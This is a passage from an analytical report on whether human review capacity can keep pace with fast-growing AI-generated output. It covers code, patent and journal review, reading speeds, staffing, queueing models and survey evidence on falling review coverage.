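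METR's figure describes how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs, as Anthropic explains in a passage that Ftrain quotes. The Decoder reports Anthropic's data on the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn is the work between one user message and the next. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. At that rate, they would become about 10 times longer in a year. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Latent Space notes that the long turns then got shorter as the number of users doubled, and recovered after the release of a new model. The turns may have shortened because new users set easier tasks.

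Neither figure measures the total hours that agents work, which is the number of users times the hours each spends times the number of agents each runs at once. In a separate Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the average user spent 20 hours a week. Someone who runs five agents throughout those hours gets 100 agent-hours a week, so the number of parallel agents could matter more than anything else in the calculation. The short median turn suggests that people still watch much of the work, and they presumably check some of it along the way. As turns lengthen, more of the checking has to wait until the end.

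### Which series to use

Platform-wide totals grow partly because more organisations adopt AI, and each new organisation brings its own staff to review the output. This effect is probably large. The number of Google Cloud customers that had processed over a trillion tokens in the previous twelve months rose from 330 to nearly 500 in one quarter. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. If total tokens grow by a factor of 4.6 while the number of customers doubles, average tokens per customer grow by a factor of only 2.3.

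Figures per engineer already account for this, so they are the best of these series for a software company. They come close to the net growth factor if engineers do the reviewing and their review hours and review time per line stay the same. Anthropic's merged code, which grows by a factor of 3.0 to 4.5 a year, is a better starting value than the 45-fold figure because the company defines what it counts. But Anthropic is a single AI developer that uses its own models very heavily, and most companies are probably behind it.

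By contrast, when contributors to an open-source project adopt agents, the project receives more pull requests but does not automatically gain maintainers to review them. The right measure is therefore growth in the total number of incoming pull requests, ideally for that project alone.

For journals, patent offices and courts, the best measure of output is the number of documents people submit. This tends to grow much more slowly than machine activity. By Gan's figures, for example, ICLR submissions grew by a factor of only 1.43. Token counts are most useful when reviewers are monitoring the agents themselves. A reviewer checking whether an agent behaved safely may need to read its reasoning and intermediate steps, so that text counts as output, though it would be overhead for a code reviewer.

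| Series | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens through Google's API | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.6 | 5.5 months | Input, reasoning and answers together |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer | 2024 to Q2 2026 | 3.0–4.5 | 5.5–7.5 months | Lines, including wordy or routine ones |
| Contributed code per Anthropic engineer | 2024 to Q3 2026 | 6.0–10.4 | 3.5–4.6 months | "Contributions", which the prospectus does not define |
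| Commits on GitHub | 2025 to mid-2026 | 14 | 3.2 months | Saved changes, often many per pull request |
| Pull requests by Devin | September 2025 to August 2026 | 12–14 | 3.2–3.4 months | One product's output, from a small base |
| Task length (METR) | Recent trend | 8 | 4 months | Size of task, not number of tasks |
| Longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns | October 2025 to January 2026 | 10 | 3.5 months | Run time of rare, long turns |
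| Median Claude Code turn | October 2025 to January 2026 | 1 | None | Run time of a typical turn |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 2019 to 2026 | 1.43 | 23 months | Documents that people chose to submit |

At Anthropic's pace, review coverage would halve every five and a half to seven and a half months after the crossover, assuming that reviewable output grows as fast as merged code and that review capacity and the load per item stay fixed.

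## How much can people read and check?

Review capacity and the load per item can both change. The limits depend on how fast people read and how much checking slows them down.

### Reading speed and checking speed

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. The average is about 320 tokens a minute, or 19,000 an hour. Practice can't raise reading speed very far, because people who read faster than 1,000 words a minute lose much of the meaning.

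Checking a text takes longer than reading it normally. In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) tracked the eye movements of 60 Swedish speakers who read short texts in different ways. Participants took longer than in normal reading when they read thoroughly or looked for spelling mistakes. They understood more than usual when reading thoroughly but less when checking spelling, so a reviewer who hunts for small errors may need a second pass to judge whether the text makes sense. Skimming is much faster than normal reading, but shallower. In *Reading and skimming clinical information*, medical students read case descriptions at 202 words a minute for comprehension and at 471 when skimming for the gist.

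Reviewers also spend much of their time on tasks other than reading. US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). In that time, someone could read about 270,000 words at normal speed, but examiners also have to search for earlier inventions, compare them with the application, write rejections and answer the applicant.

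Code review speed is usually measured in lines per hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, recommended at most 200. At that rate, developers who reviewed their own work found only a little more than half of the defects. CM Crossroads describes a large industrial study that suggested a higher limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 probably isn't looking at the code at all. According to Conley, reviewers in that study who exceeded 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. This may be partly because code with fewer defects is quicker to review.

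If a line of code averages ten tokens, reviewing 400 lines an hour means reading about 50 words a minute, roughly a fifth of normal reading speed. Reviewing 200 lines an hour is about a tenth of normal reading speed.

### How long people can keep it up

The industrial study also recommended reviewing for less than an hour at a time. How many such sessions a person can manage in a day is much less certain. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week, or one to two hours per working day.

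This is how much review developers fit around their other work, not a measured maximum. Patent examiners review full time, but their work includes searching and writing as well as reading. Still, the survey suggests that more review tires developers. Of those who could compare their work now with their work before AI-assisted coding, 56% said review drained them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed. About half said they had less patience and focus for it.

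A developer who reviews for eight hours a week can cover 3,200 lines at the faster recommended rate, or 1,600 at the slower one.

### How many readers would it take?

Google's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens, or about 24 billion words, a minute for API customers in the third quarter of 2026. At 238 words a minute, keeping up would take about 100 million people reading around the clock, or about 420 million reading 40 hours a week.

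This is an upper bound on the number of people needed to read the traffic once at normal speed. It is not a staffing need, because nobody intends to review most of those tokens, such as the models' input and hidden reasoning. The number of reviewers needed depends on what share of the tokens ends up in something a person should check. The table uses 1% as an illustration, not an estimate.

| What people do | Hours a week each | People required |
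|---|---|---|
| Read every token | 168 | 100 million |
| Read every token | 40 | 420 million |
| Read 1% of tokens | 40 | 4.2 million |
| Check 1% of tokens at 50 words a minute | 40 | 20 million |
| Check 1% of tokens at 50 words a minute | 8 | 100 million |

Slow checking and short review hours can therefore offset much of the reduction from excluding unreviewable text. If the share were 5% instead of 1%, the last row would exceed the supposed upper bound, because that bound assumes normal reading speed and a full working week.

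### How fast can capacity grow?

A year earlier, Google reported 7 billion tokens a minute, for which the same calculation gives 93 million full-time readers instead of 420 million. Expert workforces grow far more slowly than this number did.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has a strong reason to hire, because more than 830,000 applications were waiting for examination at the peak of what it calls a "pendency emergency". Even so, its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026) puts patent-examining positions at 10,834 in fiscal year 2025, 11,742 in 2027 and about 12,100 in 2031. This is average growth of 1.9% a year, with very little after 2029.

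Many new hires only replace examiners who leave. In its *Congressional Budget justifications* for 2026, the USPTO planned to recruit 1,500 examiners but expected 655 to leave. According to the law firm Sughrue (2025), the office had aimed to hire over 1,600 examiners in fiscal 2025, but a federal hiring freeze and high attrition left it with 8,516 in March 2025, down from 8,599 the year before.

New examiners also add less capacity per person than senior ones. In Frakes and Wasserman's study, junior examiners had about 45 hours for each artificial intelligence application, compared with 23 for the most senior grade. A senior colleague also had to check the juniors' decisions. If all 1,500 recruits worked at half the senior pace and all 655 leavers were senior, the office would gain the equivalent of 95 senior examiners in the first year. Many leavers are probably junior, so the true gain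 should be larger, but still well below the net increase of 845 people.

Slow growth may still be enough for the patent office, which expects new applications to increase by only about 2% a year. With the extra staff and overtime in its plan, the USPTO projects that the average wait for a first decision will fall from 18.1 months in 2027 to 12.7 in 2031. Without them, it projects a rise from 18.9 months to 22.4. The two projections differ by about 900 staff positions, or 8%. IPWatchdog's *Vidal Addresses USPTO's 'Inherited Backlog'* (2024) also describes a precedent. Government auditors found in 2007 that hiring was not enough to reduce a backlog of 730,000 applications, but the backlog later fell after the office changed its approach to recruitment.

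All of this depends on applications growing as slowly as the office expects. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. No patent office could hire examiners fast enough to keep up if an increase of that size lasted.

Scientific peer review has a similar problem. The number of published papers was already growing faster than the number of active researchers before generative AI became common. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Their time for reviewing other people's papers did not increase to match.

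Longer hours can raise review capacity sooner than hiring can. The USPTO considers an hour of overtime more efficient than a regular hour because it adds no training or leave. But if developers doubled their review time to 16 hours a week, and code grew as fast as it has at Anthropic, the crossover would come only five and a half to seven and a half months later. Fatigue might shorten that delay.

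Training helps too, but it takes time. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners who stayed at the same pay grade eventually granted fewer patents, perhaps because they had learned to write better rejections. At the most senior grade, this took years.

Better tools could speed up review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents said AI had sped up their reviews and 11% said it had slowed them down. Yet developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who did not. This suggests that the time saved has not been enough to remove the pressure, though the tools may still help, since people with the most to review may be the most likely to adopt them. Of the respondents who could compare, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

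### Does each item get quicker to check?

Naito expects judgment to take less effort as models improve, but not triage or response. The effort would fall mostly because reviewers look less carefully when errors are rare, so they miss more of those that remain. Triage will still take a lot of effort because a general-purpose model can produce any kind of statement. It might even become harder if reviewers don't know where a text came from, though nobody has measured the size of this effect. Responding will still take as much effort because people have to act on the outputs they accept.

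The argument about response is the weakest of these. A more accurate model may get more outputs accepted, which increases the number of responses but not the time each one takes. Some responses should also become shorter. A patent examiner must write a reasoned rejection to refuse an application, but according to Frakes and Wasserman, a notice of allowance requires essentially no justification. If better AI drafts led to fewer rejections, the average response would take less time. Triage is probably a small part of the load in software as well, since reviewers usually know what a pull request is meant to do.

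A model by Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes the opposing case more precise. It asks how long a reviewer should check a draft if the aim is to minimise total time, including the time somebody later spends dealing with missed defects. The answer is

checking time = κ × ln(q / q†)

where q is the share of drafts with a defect, κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there, and q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a defect takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and a missed one costs ten hours. This makes q† about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are defective, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If 1% are, less than a minute is enough.

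Naito worries about this kind of omission, but here it is sensible. The reviewer checks less only when there is less to find, so about 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect in both cases. Naito would reply that the number of defects matters in fields where a single failure can do severe harm. If volume grew tenfold while the share stayed the same, ten times as many defects would get through.

Reviewers also need to know the error rate. Suppose 10% of drafts are defective but the reviewer believes only 1% are. The reviewer then saves about 12 minutes per draft, but ten times as many defects get through, and dealing with them brings the total loss to 33.5 minutes per draft.

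Making drafts easier to check avoids this trade-off. If sources or tests halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time at a 10% error rate would fall from about 12 minutes to 8, and the share of defective drafts that get through would also halve. Lijo's model supports the view that clear, well-tested output is quicker to review, but he has not tested this prediction on people.

The survey evidence is mixed. In Newman and colleagues' study, 47% of developers said pull-request descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before AI-assisted coding, while 20% said more often. But 60% said overly large changes had become more common, and 13% said less common. Authors were also more often unable to explain their own changes, so clearer descriptions did not necessarily mean that anyone understood the code.

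In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners how they review code written by people and by AI. For AI-written code, 61% required more evidence before approval. They were less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient and more likely to run the code or rewrite part of it themselves. This suggests that L is higher for AI-written code than for human code, at least for now, but the researchers did not time any reviews. The survey also doesn't show whether L is rising, since reviewers might relax as they gain experience with AI code.

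In *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess an AI deliverable. Lijo reports that people took about 404 minutes to do the tasks themselves, so experts who stopped producing work and only reviewed it could check roughly 3.7 times their old output. If output grew as fast as Anthropic's merged code, by a factor of 3.0 to 4.5 a year, it would pass that level after 10 to 14 months. The ratio of production time to review time may be quite different for code, and the test used models from 2025.

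### When examiners get less time

Organisations can also reduce L by giving reviewers less time. Naito cites Frakes and Wasserman's patent study as evidence that this makes review worse. Each rise in pay grade cut an examiner's time per application by 10% to 15%, so an examiner who rose from the junior to the senior grade had about half as long. The study used more than a million applications and followed the same examiners through their promotions. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners did not simply receive easier ones.

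As their hours fell, examiners searched less for earlier inventions. They also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier sources. Across the full range of promotions, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis accounted for experience. The additional patents appear to have been weaker, since inventors with US patents became less likely to win protection for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application.

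Promotions change more than the time available. At the highest grades, examiners can also approve decisions without a colleague's signature, which could make them more lenient. This can't fully explain the rise in grant rates, because they also rose after earlier promotions that didn't change who could sign off on decisions. Growing experience doesn't explain the pattern well either, because grant rates jumped at promotion and later fell among examiners who stayed at the same grade.

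Lack of time leads patent examiners to err toward approval, partly because the law requires them to grant an application unless they can give a reason to refuse it. A journal that rejects papers by default might instead turn away more good work when its reviewers lack time.

Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that doubling examination time would reduce the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). The patent office would need about twice as many examiner hours for the same applications, but it currently plans to add only about 12% more positions between 2025 and 2031.

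## What happens to the work that reviewers cannot reach?

No staffing plan in the previous section comes close to matching output that doubles every year, so an organisation eventually has to decide what to do with the work its reviewers can't reach. In the worked example at the start, output doubled to 4,000 items a week, but the organisation's 100 reviewers still checked 2,000 for 30 minutes each, and the rest went out unreviewed. The organisation could instead have queued the extra 2,000, limited production to what reviewers could check, or told reviewers to spend 15 minutes on each item.

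| What gives way | Released per week | Reviewed for 30 minutes | Minutes per reviewed item | Added to backlog per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Waiting time | 2,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Output | 2,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Depth of review | 4,000 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Every row results from the same shortage of 1,000 review hours a week, and most organisations will probably end up with a mixture. But managers are much more likely to notice a long queue or a drop in output than a fall in coverage. Suppose that 5% of outputs contain an error and a 30-minute review always finds it. At the start, reviewers catch 100 errors a week. If coverage falls, they still catch 100 a week after three years, but another 700 get through. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, and here that number doesn't change.

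### Backlogs and delay

A queue is stable only if work arrives more slowly on average than people can deal with it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply this classical result to a team that handles tasks either by hand or by checking AI drafts. They define the load, ρ, as the demand for people's time divided by the time available, or V × L / C in the notation used so far. If ρ reaches 1, waiting times grow without limit.

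The reviewers in the example start with a load of exactly 1. If output then doubles smoothly each year and all of it joins the queue, the backlog after one year is about 46,000 items. The team clears 2,000 items a week, so a new item waits 23 weeks. After two years, the backlog is about 242,000 items and the wait is 2.3 years.

These waits come from dividing the backlog by the number of items cleared per week, a relationship known as Little's law. The law describes long-run averages in a stable queue, but if reviewers take items in order of arrival, the same division gives a new item's wait even while the queue is growing. Clearing a backlog takes more review capacity than keeping it from growing. If the organisation doubled its reviewers after the first year and output stopped growing, the backlog would stay at 46,000 and the wait would be 11 or 12 weeks indefinitely.

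Delays can become serious before the load reaches 1, because work arrives unevenly and some items take longer than others. If arrivals are random, the average wait is

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average handling time

where c² measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). Take one of the 100 reviewers, who has a personal list of items, and let c² be 1. At a load of 80%, an item waits for two hours of review time. At 90% it waits for four and a half hours, at 95% for nine and a half, and at 99% for almost 50, which is five weeks for somebody who reviews for 10 hours a week. With output doubling yearly, the load rises from 90% to 100% in eight weeks, so the steep part of the curve passes quickly.

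If all 100 reviewers drew from one shared queue instead of separate ones, waits at the same load would be at most a hundredth as long. Pooling keeps delays small until the load is extremely close to 1, but it adds no capacity. A large team with a short queue may therefore be only weeks from overload.

AI can also lengthen the queue while saving time on the average task, because it can raise c². In an illustrative case from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. An AI draft takes half an hour to check, but 15% of drafts contain an error that slips through and comes back as repair work, which brings the average to 51 minutes. Most AI tasks are quick and a few are very slow, so c² is 1.25 instead of 0.10. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If nine arrive every ten hours, the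 average wait is about 5.0 hours by hand and 3.1 hours with AI. In this example, AI shortens the queue only when the team would be working at more than about 76% of its capacity without it.

AI can also bring an overloaded team back within capacity, provided that checking and repairing its output takes less time in total than doing the task by hand. With the same numbers, a team that receives 10% more tasks than it can handle manually would need to send at least 61% of them through AI. Once tasks exceed manual capacity by about 18%, the team is overloaded even if AI drafts everything. The calculation holds the number of tasks fixed, but review is difficult because AI increases that number. Bartolucci and Vivo leave the question of how demand responds to future work.

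### Reviews with a deadline

For some actions, a late review is useless. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, describes software that enforces rules on AI agents while they run and suspends certain actions until a person decides on them. He compares the expected wait with the action's "reversibility window", the time before it becomes harder or more expensive to undo. If the wait is longer than the window, either the action has already done its damage when the person reviews it, or it is delayed until it is no longer useful. Besanson treats this comparison as a test of whether oversight is effective in the sense of Article 14.

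One of Besanson's examples is an agent that places purchase orders. Orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system refuses them if nobody answers. If five managers are on duty and a decision takes five minutes on average, they can handle 60 requests an hour. In the standard queueing model he uses, the average wait is then 2.8 minutes at 48 requests an hour, 7.6 minutes at 54, and 17.6 minutes at 57, which is past the ten-minute deadline.

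Even when the average wait is below the deadline, many requests can miss it. At 54 requests an hour, about 28% would wait more than ten minutes if they all stayed in the queue. Refusing late requests shortens the queue somewhat, but a sizeable share of legitimate orders would still fail because no manager was free.

Besanson insists that the system refuse late requests by default, since one that approved them would stop providing oversight when it was busiest. In the terms of the table above, refusal gives up output to preserve coverage, and approval does the reverse. He also suggests a tighter escalation rule to shorten long waits, but this helps only if the rule flags actions earlier. If it flags more actions, his formula implies a longer wait.

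### How a queue changes the review itself

The coverage formula treats the load per item, L, as fixed, but people with a long queue have good reason to change it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance is above

π* = θ / (κ × K)

Here K is the loss from an error that gets out, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue by an hour of checking. A busier queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. For drafts above the threshold, checking time follows a logarithm, as in Lijo's formula in the previous section, except that the threshold now depends on how busy the queue is.

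In one numerical example, a riskier mix of drafts lengthens the queue enough to raise the review threshold from 11% to 33%, so reviewers pass drafts unchecked even when the chance of an error is almost one in three. Given their costs, this is the best use of their time, but it means a team can lower its standards when its AI is producing worse work.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) reach a similar result for systems in which AI decides the easy cases and sends the risky ones to people. They prove that the best threshold for human review never falls as the backlog grows. In their model, the AI also becomes less reliable from time to time, which is a reason to send more cases to people who may already have a backlog.

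They also find a limit to what any threshold can achieve. If the cases that a safety rule requires people to review alone arrive faster than people can review them, either the queue grows without limit or the organisation breaks its rule. In the running example, a rule that people must check the riskiest 40% of outputs requires 1,600 reviews a week after one year, which the team can manage, and 3,200 after two, which it can't. The team reaches its limit after about 1.3 years.

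Wang and Rachev's simulation is less convincing than their proof. A threshold that adjusted to the queue and to the AI's reliability cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed one. But under the fixed threshold, the five reviewers had very little to do, with an average queue of only 0.22 tasks, even though the rate of severe errors was 41%. A better fixed threshold would probably have closed much of the gap. The paper also gives the reviewers' combined capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers handling 1.2 each would handle 6.

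### When missed errors come back

Simple coverage models also assume that reviewers spend no more time on an output once it is released without review. Suppose instead that 5% of unreviewed outputs fail, and that the same team repairs them before reviewing anything else, at four hours per repair. After one year, with 4,000 outputs a week, coverage is 17% instead of the 50% it would be without repairs. The team releases 3,333 outputs a week without review, of which about 167 fail. Repairing those takes 667 of the team's 1,000 hours, and the remaining 333 hours are enough to review only 667 outputs. At 5,000 outputs a week, which the organisation reaches after about 1.3 years, repairs take up all the reviewers' time and coverage is zero.

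The failure rate and repair time are invented, and in practice many defects surface months later or not at all. Still, the example shows that coverage can fall much faster than C / (V × L) if the same people do both review and repair. If customers or another department deal with the failures, the team's own figures look better, but the work has only moved to them. Bartolucci and Vivo give the same warning about AI projects that appear to save time.

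Repairs also take up much of developers' time in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026), a simulation that searches for the cheapest mix of developers and agents. With the cheapest and most capable agents tested, developers in the best teams spend a median of 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. This is partly a sensible division of labour, because the agents write the new features.

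### Does review thin out or collapse?

If reviewers spread their hours over everything, each item gets less time every year. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that understanding a decision takes some minimum amount of time, and that once the time per decision drops below it, people approve on the basis of signals such as a passed test. They call this abrupt change a "phase transition", and it happens when G / H, their ratio of decisions to verification capacity, exceeds a threshold τ that depends on the setting.

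They don't measure τ. Their examples are schematic, and they say the argument requires only that a threshold exists. One almost certainly does, since nobody can understand a complicated change in two seconds. But we can't infer from this whether any real team is near its threshold, or whether the decline before that point is already serious.

The collapse also depends on how reviewers divide their time. Suppose a useful review takes at least ten minutes. Reviewers who give every output equal time stay above that minimum until output has tripled, after about 1.6 years, and then do no useful reviews. If they instead give ten minutes each to as many outputs as they can, they would still cover 75% after two years. Romanchuk and Bondar assume that every decision needs its own formal approval, which encourages reviewers to divide their time among all the items. But a reviewer could sign a quarter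 of the items unread and study the rest.

Existing evidence suggests a gradual decline, at least at first. The patent examiners in Frakes and Wasserman's study became gradually more lenient as their time per application shrank. They still had many hours for each application, though, so they may have been far above any threshold. Even if every reviewer had a sharp limit, it would vary by person and by item, so the average across an organisation would probably decline smoothly.

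### When nothing ships without review

An organisation that refuses to release unreviewed work keeps coverage at 100%, and its output can grow only as fast as review does. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / k]

where f is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If people used to spend 80% of their time writing and 20% reviewing, making the writing ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of about 3.6. Even instant writing gives a factor of only 5. This assumes that everyone who used to write moves over to reviewing. The team in the running example has no such reserve, so its output stays at 2,000 a week however many agents it runs.

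Supervision can slow production even earlier. In Herbold's simulation, agents in five of the eight roles, including those that write features and fix bugs, take up developers' time while they work. A team can't run more of these agents than its developers can monitor, so some of the excess output is never produced.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI's gains shrink on the way to a finished product. The study covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026, and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

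| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps also increased, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Unreviewed AI output contributes nothing in this model. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. At that value, the most a stage's output can grow when it receives unlimited input from the stage before is a factor of

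(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, even infinite code raises output at the next stage by only 26%. If θ is 0.9, it slightly more than doubles it. As in Amdahl's law, the human part sets a ceiling.

This is good evidence of a bottleneck, but much weaker evidence that the bottleneck is review. Reviewers work on pull requests, which rose almost as much as commits. The large drop comes later, between pull requests and projects, where a shortage of ideas, users or time to plan could matter just as much as review. Release counts can also miss growth in output, since a team that publishes a new version every month may keep doing so with three times as many changes in each. The figures don't measure review coverage either, because releases could have risen by 30% with careful review of every change or with hardly any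 review at all.

Catalini and colleagues make the more general argument that verification is becoming the scarce input to the economy. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making it cheaper to carry out tasks, while checking them depends on experienced people's time. It also depends on how long the truth takes to emerge. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and somebody has to carry the risk until then. In their model, the useful work that agents do is

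verifiable share × total agent work

so more agents add little if people can't check what they produce.

But the work that reviewers cannot reach doesn't necessarily go unused. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy much of it, because the firms get the savings while others bear part of the risk. Measured output then rises faster than useful output. A shortage of reviewers can therefore lead to either Amdahl's ceiling or falling coverage, depending on the organisation's incentives.

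How much an organisation loses by waiting for review depends on what unreviewed work is worth. Both economic models assume that it is worth nothing, which seems too pessimistic for most software. If 95% of the 2,000 unreviewed outputs are fine, releasing them gives the organisation 1,900 good outputs and 100 bad ones each week. The organisation gains overall unless a bad output loses it more than 19 times what a good one brings in. If the likely error is a typo on a web page, it should release the work. For a payment system or a medical device, it may well be better to hold the work back, especially if the losses would fall on other people.

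### Limits on intake

A company can reduce output by running fewer agents, but patent offices and journals have to limit what they accept for review. Naito proposes a system that does this without judging a submission's content. It estimates the review load from features a computer can count, such as claims, pages and references. Each verified person has an allowance, and anyone who exceeds it, or submits something unusually heavy, must spend their own time waiting for each extra item. The institution also fixes reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week.

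His Proposition 2 gives three results about what such a cap can guarantee. They follow from how the backlog changes between periods. If K is the cap on review hours, Q the backlog in hours and A the hours of work admitted in a period, the next period's backlog is the larger of zero and Q + A − K.

- Review time never exceeds K, however much work arrives. Reviewers can give each item the full time it needs, even if the system underestimated the load, because unfinished work carries over to the next period.
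- The backlog stays bounded only if the institution also controls admissions. If the admitted work exceeds K on average, the queue grows forever.
- If demand compounds and the backlog stays bounded, the share of demand that the institution admits must shrink towards zero at the same rate.

In the running example, a cap of 1,000 hours admits the same share of outputs each year as reviewers covered in the original example, falling to 12.5% after three years. The cap protects the depth of review and keeps the other outputs from being released unchecked, but it doesn't increase the share of work that people review, and it turns away more outputs each year. Naito defends it by arguing that an overloaded institution rations review anyway, through delays and declining scrutiny, and that explicit rules at least allow people to contest the result.

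arXiv, the website where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, now has a limit of this kind. According to Naito, it restricted every submitter, careful or careless, to two papers a month in 2026. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv also threatens to suspend authors for a year if they leave unchecked AI output, such as invented references, in their papers.

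Naito says that a binding limit on submissions stops volume from growing. This is true only if the number of submitters stays the same. If everybody submits two papers a month and the number of submitters grows by 20% a year, the number of papers also grows by 20% a year. Co-authors could also get around the limit by taking turns to submit.

People adapt to limits in other ways too. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of their protection. Specifications have been getting longer for two decades at patent offices that charge for claims but effectively not for length. AI makes this kind of rewriting easy, so Naito's score combines several features. He still expects submitters to learn to game it eventually. Limits can also fail in court. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule limiting each application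 to 25 claims, at most five of them independent, and withdrew it two years later after a legal challenge.

In Naito's simulations, his system delays the point at which demand exceeds capacity by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. He assumed the input ranges instead of estimating them from data, and in most runs the advantage disappears if the system's effect on load fades within about six years.

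## Has measured coverage fallen as the model predicts?

Two studies from 2026 measured human code review while AI output was growing, one at a single company and the other across open-source AI projects. Neither tested the coverage formula, but both published enough figures to test it. The predictions below are this report's own calculations from those figures.

### A company that doubled its output

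*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The study used the company's review records and AI coding tool logs, and separated human reviews from bot reviews.

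The company reached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 2.1 times as many pull requests as in the first four months of 2025. The company also had about 1.5 times as many active developers, so total volume was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers also grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes at least one written comment. A silent approval is a human approval with no written comment. The predictions in the table assume each reviewer kept doing the same number of reviews, so predicted coverage falls to 1.5 / 3.1, or 48%, of its earlier level.

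| Share of pull requests with | Before | After | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 43% |
| Substantive review | about 39% | about 21% | 19% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% | 24% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% | no prediction |

The prediction for substantive review is close, but the prediction for all human review is 25 percentage points too low. The median reviewer gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before, which explains the difference, while still writing about three commented reviews a month. With those two rates, the formula gives 19% for substantive review and 48% for silent approval, or 67% in total, compared with the measured 68%.

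This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because commented reviews per reviewer stayed flat, and given that, the formula must come out about right. The informative result is that reviewers who could have written more commented reviews when their work doubled didn't, on the whole, do so.

They probably had time for more reviews, though. Even at an hour each, three commented reviews a month take far less time than the 6 to 10 hours a week that the median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey spent on review. "Capacity" at this company therefore seems to mean the time that people chose, or were allowed, to spend on careful review. People might have spent more time on it if the company had rewarded review as well as merged pull requests.

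The study also didn't time any reviews, so the calculation uses the number of reviewers in place of hours and assumes the load per item stayed the same. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, while the average grew by only about 16%, going by the study's monthly totals. If review time grew in proportion to size, the prediction for substantive review would be 16% using the average and 11% using the median. The measured 21% would then mean that reviewers spent more time reviewing than before, or read each line less carefully. We can't tell which from the records, because a single comment is enough to make a review substantive.

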